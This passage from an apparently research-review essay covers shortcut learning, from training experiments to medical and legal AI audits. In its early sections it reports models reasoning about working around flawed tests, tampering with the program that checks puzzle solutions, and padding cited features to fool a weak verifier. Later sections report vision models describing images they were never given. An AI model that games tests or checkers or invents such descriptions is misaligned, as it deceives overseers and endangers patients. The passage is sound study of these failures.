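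The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and checked many of them by hand. They then trained the model on these solutions without the instruction to cheat. Although every training example ended in honest code, the trained model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same type. When they left the instruction in place during training, cheating fell.

The traces are the likely reason. About half of them mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered working around the test but then wrote the correct function. Training on that solution teaches the model to write correct code, but also to think about working around tests.

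Training on the same solutions also increased cheating in GPT-4o. It reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, though, cheating was more common than after training that kept the original instruction. The honest endings probably reduce cheating while the dubious reasoning increases it, and which effect is larger depends on how much the model cheated before training.

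The code in these solutions came from a proper reading of the problem, so they aren't quite ungrounded correct answers. But they support a related point, that two training sets can both contain only correct answers and still lead to different behaviour later. It would help to train the model on the code without the traces, a test that several readers requested in the comments on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* and that the researchers had not run. One reader also pointed out that teaching a model to write a certain kind of reasoning isn't the same as strengthening whatever computation originally produced it. The experiment is better evidence for the first effect than for the second.

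Azarbal and others later reversed this technique. They generated answers under instructions that discouraged bad behaviour, then trained the model on those answers under more permissive instructions, so that the good behaviour would carry over.

A little bad data can teach a model to cheat when the examples end in cheating. In Countdown-Code, an environment described by Wang (2026) and others, models can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Models learned to tamper after training on data in which only a small fraction of examples showed tampering. The maze models could ignore a trace because it had no bearing on the path, but tampering works on any puzzle, so copying it helps a model pass the check.

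### Training that selects among existing behaviours

A model can also give correct answers for good reasons in training and fail completely elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that do this (the same experiment appears in *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*). They put a tag, either A or B, in front of each school science question and trained a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions tagged A and refuses those tagged B, and Bob does the reverse. The model learned to play each character about half the time.

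Next they trained the model further on questions tagged A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions tagged B fell from 40% to zero. The model had learned to act as Alice all the time, and Alice doesn't answer questions tagged B, though the model hadn't forgotten any science. Training on questions tagged B instead made it act as Bob, with the opposite result.

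The mathematics is simple if training changes only how often each behaviour appears. Let wᵢ be the share of the time that the model follows behaviour i, rᵢ the average reward for that behaviour, and r̄ the model's overall average reward. Each share depends on a score ηᵢ, which training changes at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Behaviours that get more reward than average become more common, and eventually only the best-rewarded ones remain. If two tie for best, the one that was more common at the start increases faster.

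To see how that last result applies to shortcuts, suppose a model follows a cue 60% of the time, uses the evidence 30% of the time and guesses the other 10%, and that both the cue and the evidence always give the right answer in training. Rewarding correct answers eliminates the guessing, but it also increases the cue's lead over the evidence. This is only a rough guide, because real training also changes the behaviours themselves. But it suggests why rewarding correct answers can't be relied on to make a model use the right evidence when a shortcut scores just as well.

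Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models, and with two different sets of questions in place of the tags. Performance on the untrained set again fell to zero. In another version, they tagged questions with years and trained the model first on 2025 and then on 2026. It improved on each year in turn but never answered a question from 2027. They had given it no behaviour that covered 2027, so training had none to select. The researchers stress that these models are artificial and that their failures may not resemble natural ones.

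An audit of Alice's correct answers could easily miss the problem. Her answers depend on the content of the question, so they would pass a removal test, and any working she showed could be valid. Changing the tag would reveal the problem immediately, but someone would first have to suspect the tag. Low reliance on wrong evidence therefore can't guarantee that a model will keep working, because whether it uses the right evidence can itself depend on a cue.

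### Why some corrections helped

The quality of the training signal explains much of the difference between these results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates this effect by changing only the checker on a task where the model has to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. With an exact checker, the model's average score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87 over two training runs. When only the outcome was rewarded, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, and its score drifted down to 0.71.

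Weaker checkers led to cheating. One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to produce the decision, which is the sufficiency score used in removal tests. The model learned to cite eight features when three would do, since a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. The checker's score did not reveal the problem. A measure of grounding that works well for diagnosis can stop working once a model is trained against it.

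Ross and colleagues had a precise signal because they knew exactly where the grey squares were. Zhang, Ren and colleagues had a similar advantage, since they had planted the patch themselves and used counterexamples to weaken the model's reliance on it. HINT and SCR had a vague signal, often aimed at the wrong objects, and their gains came from something else. The process reward models gave a signal of intermediate precision, which may be why they helped as a filter but did harm as a reward.

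Even a precise signal helps only if it applies to something that affects the answer. Correcting the objects in GQA changed what the model could base its answers on, but correcting the maze traces made little difference on familiar mazes because the models could find the path without the traces.

How much correcting the evidence helps also depends on whether the test makes the shortcut unreliable. On VQA-CPv2 and in the digit experiment, the shift made a useful cue unreliable, so relying on it less was bound to help. The mathematics studies measured accuracy on ordinary tests, where memorised answers may still work. They show that rewarding sound derivations can produce better solvers, but not how much of that advantage would remain after a change designed to defeat the shortcut. Testing this would also require the control that Shrestha and colleagues used, a model given the same amount of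 extra training but with random corrections.

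## Deployed systems and the value of an audit before release

In systems built for real use, unlike in planted-cue experiments, a cue usually comes from how people collected the data, and it may go unnoticed. Medicine has some of the best-documented cases, partly because researchers can take a system trained at one hospital and test it at another.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so an X-ray's source was a strong cue for pneumonia. A separate network could also detect this cue easily, recognising X-rays from these two sources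 more than 99.9% of the time.

The table gives each network's AUC for detecting pneumonia.

| Training data | Test: both hospitals together | Test: NIH only | Test: Mount Sinai only | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | – | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | – | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at their lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on that test but 0.815 in Indiana. A developer could have predicted from the original data that the score would drop elsewhere, because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

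This network still scored highest of the three in Indiana, although the data there included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rank the networks reliably. Relying on the hospital made this network look much better than it was, but doesn't seem to have made it the worst choice.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by drawing groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, networks did better on the combined test than when the rates were equal, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

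DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Several early systems for detecting COVID-19 had learned from data in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. The researchers built networks the same way, and these lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals.

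Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. By the log odds they report, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches almost never had as large an effect. Performance at new hospitals fell as much for simpler networks, and as much when the only positive cases scored were those with disease visible to a radiologist. This makes it less likely that the drop came from overly complex networks or from positive cases without visible disease.

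The same misleading cue can also predict the diagnosis at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks used the patient's position in the image, which was linked to diagnosis in both datasets. They therefore warn that a system can pass an external test while relying on the wrong evidence.

Those networks were copies of published designs, but similar problems occur in products. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless marks, including two smartphone apps for consumers. They generated pairs of altered photographs that a system classified differently, and two dermatologists noted how the photographs in each pair differed. The systems used features that doctors use, such as darker pigment, but also the texture of the surrounding skin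 and the photograph's colour balance.

All five did poorly on the one collection that none of them had trained on. This could be the failure one would predict from the wrong evidence, but the collection also had rarer diseases and more varied skin tones, which may have made the evidence itself harder to use.

### Medical models that answer without the image

Newer medical systems combine images with text, so they can also take an answer from the wording of the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six tests, three of them medical. Four frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a large chest X-ray test. It beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. *Do Medical Vision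 Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also concludes that accuracy on standard medical image tests overstates visual reasoning.

These results are a serious criticism of the tests, but the models may still use an image when they have one. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found some evidence of this in 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, so it had apparently been relying on familiar combinations of options. Its score with the image rose to 90.9%. Irrelevant options are easier to rule out, which explains at least part of the rise, but losing the familiar combinations did no visible harm when GPT-5 had the image.

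Changing the evidence lowered accuracy more. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. The effect also varies between models. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that four models lost between 2.4 and 27.9 points on 60 Italian clinical questions when the image was substituted.

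Uploads can fail, so a missing image is a realistic shift. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they hadn't supplied, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from absent images included melanoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A developer can find this failure before release by leaving out the image.

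Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, came closer to an audit of correct answers. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether there was fluid around the lungs, and then swapped in another patient's X-ray. Four systems clearly used the image, but when the correct answer for the new X-ray was the opposite, they still kept 40% to 52% of the answers they had originally got right.

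Some of those answers were grounded. One of the four systems was a classifier that receives the X-ray but not the wording of the question, and it kept 40% of its correct answers. A system that uses every X-ray but misreads many of them will often repeat the old answer by mistake. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, is a clearer case of ungrounded answers because it said "yes" to every question it answered.

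Lotfinia and colleagues then repeated the swaps on CheXpert, a different collection of X-rays. All eight systems behaved much as before, and the four that used the image showed no general loss. But the accuracy of a text-only model, included for comparison, fell from 57.5% to 47.1%. It had answered "yes" to more than 90% of the original questions, and "yes" was correct for about 60% of the original questions but only 47% of the new ones. The drop came from the researchers' choice of questions, but a hospital with fewer sick patients could have the same effect.

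### Predicting tribunal decisions from the judge's own account

Models that predict legal judgments can rely on the wrong evidence when their input reveals the verdict. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained models to predict whether claims at UK employment tribunals would succeed. Such predictions are useful before a hearing, but the summaries they used came from decisions that judges wrote afterwards. Reviewers found that 289 of the 1,128 test claims (26%) revealed the outcome.

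Nearly all the standard classifiers did substantially better on these leaky claims than on clean ones. The exception, which scored 0.01 lower on the leaky claims, considered only single words, so it couldn't use a phrase such as "judgment for claimant" as a unit.

The researchers then took the best model they could easily inspect, which used three-word phrases, and removed 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other outcomes.

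| Phrases available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.3 |
| Suspect phrases removed from the test only | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without suspect phrases | 61.6 |
| Suspect phrases only | 56.1 |

Two legal experts who saw the same summaries scored about 51. A quarter of the claims were leaky, but removing the suspect phrases lowered the original model's score by only 1.4 points.

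This doesn't establish that the model would do nearly as well before a hearing. A language model chose the suspect phrases, and a law professor agreed with only 53% of its classifications in a sample of 30. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common type of claim, which everyone involved would know before the hearing. Other clues surely remained, because even with 200 phrases deleted, the text was still a judge's account written after the decision. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work in which predictions for the European Court of Human Rights got worse when models used documents from before the judgment, though those documents may also have lacked relevant facts.

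### Which audits people publish

An audit that finds a model basing its diagnoses on a hospital tag makes a more interesting paper than one that finds nothing, so the published cases probably exaggerate the link with failure. Suppose researchers audit 100 systems. Thirty rely on a cue such as the tag, and 12 of those (40%) fail at a new site. Of the other 70, 21 (30%) fail. If only the cases with both a cue and a failure are published, readers will see 12 systems that relied on wrong evidence and failed. They could easily conclude that such systems always fail, when in this example 40% do, compared with 30% of the others.

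Some loss of accuracy at a new site is also normal. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse. Someone who predicted, without any audit, that a system would lose some accuracy would therefore be right about four times in five.

A few null results do get published, often alongside positive ones. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, studied a skin model that was worse at recognising acne in older patients. The unfairness didn't change systematically when they trained versions that held more or less information about age. Age had seemed the obvious shortcut, because acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the researchers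 could estimate a patient's age from the model's internal activity. The same method did find a shortcut based on race in a model for detecting enlarged hearts.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that detectors for differences in sharpness and contrast found both cues in COVIDx, an early COVID-19 data set that computer scientists assembled, but neither in three data sets that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain cues that the detectors weren't designed to find.

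### Estimating the loss without data from the new site

A study that covers many data sets gives a fairer picture than a collection of striking cases. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, used 13 medical data sets, including X-rays, heart recordings, lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. For each task they trained one model normally and another on scrambled data, for example X-rays with the pixels in random order. No doctor could read such an X-ray, so anything the second model gets right must come from properties like overall brightness, which often depend on the equipment. Their estimate is

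estimated AUC at a new site = ordinary AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

One chest X-ray model had an ordinary AUC of 0.85, and its scrambled counterpart scored 0.63. The formula, which subtracts the scrambled AUC from the ordinary AUC and adds 0.5, gives 0.72, close to the model's actual AUC of 0.73 on another hospital's data. For heart recordings, the formula gives 0.90 − 0.88 + 0.5 = 0.52, well below the actual figure of 0.70.

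Across the 11 pairs of original and outside data in their results, the estimate was off by about 0.05 on average, while the ordinary AUC was off by about 0.17. The estimate was closer in eight of the 11. In the published figures, the correlation between the scrambled AUC and the loss at the new site is 0.90, falling to 0.66 after controlling for the ordinary AUC.

This is some of the best evidence that a measurement made before release can forecast losses on real medical data. Several of the pairs share a data set, so they carry less information than 11 independent pairs would. The scrambled model, which isn't the one a hospital would use, has a score that measures how much a cue could help. The released model may rely on something else, which may be why the estimate for heart recordings was too pessimistic.

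### What reading correct answers adds

Developers already review errors, test on new data and look at the model's confidence, so an audit of correct answers is useful only if it finds problems that these checks miss.

Errors are the natural place to start because there are fewer of them and they are easier to interpret. An error caused by a cue shows which way the system goes when the cue and the evidence disagree. But errors can understate a cue's importance. The cue-heavy system from the earlier arithmetic gets 41% of its correct answers from the cue, but only 25% of its wrong ones. A perfectly reliable cue, such as the source of the COVID-19 X-rays, causes no errors on an ordinary test, so reading errors would never expose it.

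Testing on data from the place of use measures the loss directly, including losses unrelated to wrong evidence. It is the better test if a developer has enough of that data, but often there isn't enough. With 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for the combined network ran from 0.745 to 0.885, a range that spans mediocre to good systems. A single outside test is also little help in predicting performance at the next hospital unless someone knows why the system did well or badly.

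Confidence is easy to record, and under some distribution shifts it separates right answers from wrong ones quite well. It seems much less useful for separating grounded answers from ungrounded ones. The systems that Lotfinia and colleagues tested were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the region radiologists had marked than in correct answers that did not. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) state a similar finding for medical models in the full title of *Conviction Without Evidence*, that "verdict stability is independent of visual grounding".

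An audit of correct answers is most valuable when a cue that is very reliable in the available data is likely to fail in deployment, and no deployment data exist yet. Otherwise, it mainly helps explain problems that easier checks have already found.

### How many answers to read

The sample size depends on how precise the ungrounded share has to be. For a random sample, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

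where p is the expected share and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If p is about 30% and the margin is 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 320 correct answers.

If reviewers find no ungrounded answers among 300, they can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1%. When the true share is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%.

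That limit applies to correct answers as a whole. If children make up 2% of the patients, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If reviewers find no ungrounded answers among those six, the developer can conclude only that the ungrounded share for children is below about 39%. A developer who is worried about a particular group has to sample it separately. The calculation also accounts only for sampling error, so if reviewers often misjudge the evidence, the estimate will be wrong even if it is precise.

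### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer wants to sell emergency departments a system that finds 90% of collapsed lungs on an ordinary test. The numbers in this example are made up.

The developer draws a random sample of 320 X-rays on which the system correctly found a collapsed lung. Radiologists cover the part of each X-ray that shows the collapse, and the system still gives the same answer on 96 of them. The ungrounded share is therefore 30%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

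Many of those 96 X-rays show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already, so the system may be detecting the treatment instead of the condition. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, includes chest drains among the known cues.

To test this, the developer edits the drain out of every sampled X-ray that has one, including those whose answers looked grounded. As a control, the developer erases an area of the same size elsewhere in each of these X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues used a similar control when they covered parts of X-rays. Suppose removing the drain changes 64 of the 320 answers, or 20%, and the control edits change almost none. The other ungrounded answers may depend on a different cue, or on signs of collapse that the radiologists didn't cover.

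What remains is to estimate how often the drain will be missing in use. If b is the share of these drain-dependent cases in which there will be no drain, then

detection rate in use = 0.90 × (1 − 0.20 × b)

This is the earlier loss formula written in terms of quantities an audit can measure. In an emergency department, almost no patients have a drain yet, so b is close to 1 and the system should find about 72% of collapsed lungs, though sampling error alone gives a range of 68% to 76%. On a ward that monitors patients after treatment, b might be 0.05.

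The table adds a competing system that relies on a printed label from one brand of scanner, which the ward is about to replace.

| System and place of use | Ungrounded share | Answers lost without the cue | How often the cue will be missing | Detection rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain system, emergency department | 30% | 20% | 100% | 72% |
| Drain system, treatment ward | 30% | 20% | 5% | 89% |
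| Label system, treatment ward with new scanner | 10% | 9% | 100% | 82% |

Relying only on the ungrounded share would lead to some error in each of these decisions. If every ungrounded answer is treated as a future error, the drain system's predicted detection rate is 63% everywhere, which is too low an estimate for the emergency department and far too low for the ward. Choosing the system with the smaller ungrounded share would give the ward the system that misses more collapsed lungs.

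The developer also has to test for false alarms by adding a drain to X-rays without a collapsed lung, because doctors use drains for other conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. If adding a drain changes the result to positive for 40% of these X-rays, and 2% of patients without a collapsed lung have a drain, then drains will cause false alarms in about 0.8% of those patients. That rate might be acceptable in a hospital where a radiologist checks every alarm.

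Before relying on the 72%, the developer should look for archived X-rays that doctors took before inserting a drain. If the system finds about 72% of collapsed lungs in those, it isn't ready for emergency departments, although it might suit the ward. If it finds 85%, the edits probably disturbed the pictures in some other way. Untreated collapses may also be easier or harder to see than treated ones, and editing the drain can't account for that.

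### Rules and costs

Regulators have begun to describe what developers of medical AI should report. In January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers how developers manage a device over its lifetime and what they submit before selling it. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a system for its users. A model card would be a sensible place to name a suspected cue and report how the system performs without it. The draft's recommendations are non-binding, so it doesn't require an audit.

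Some laws make the evidence matter even when the answer is right. Lee and colleagues point to rules that forbid using protected characteristics in certain decisions. A lender whose model relies on a forbidden characteristic can break such a rule even if every prediction is accurate. Accuracy on new data can't show whether that has happened, so checking what the decision depended on is necessary whether or not the check predicts failure.

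The workload of an audit depends mostly on how long an expert needs for each answer. Watson and colleagues told their reviewers to expect about 1.5 minutes per claim, which included predicting the outcome as well as looking for leaks. At that rate, one reviewer would need eight hours to check 320 answers, and two reviewers who each checked all of them would need sixteen hours in total. But the case summaries averaged only about 80 words. A long mathematical derivation or a record of an agent's work would take much longer, and DeGrave, Cai and colleagues needed two dermatologists to go through thousands of altered images.

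Swapping or removing images takes less expert time once the images have reliable labels. If Lotfinia and colleagues had used all nine versions of the image for each of their 2,548 questions, each system would have had to produce about 23,000 short answers, which a computer can do without supervision. For outsiders, access can be a bigger obstacle than the time and computing an audit requires. When DeGrave, Cai and colleagues were choosing skin-cancer systems to audit, the developers of several other systems declined to provide their full models.
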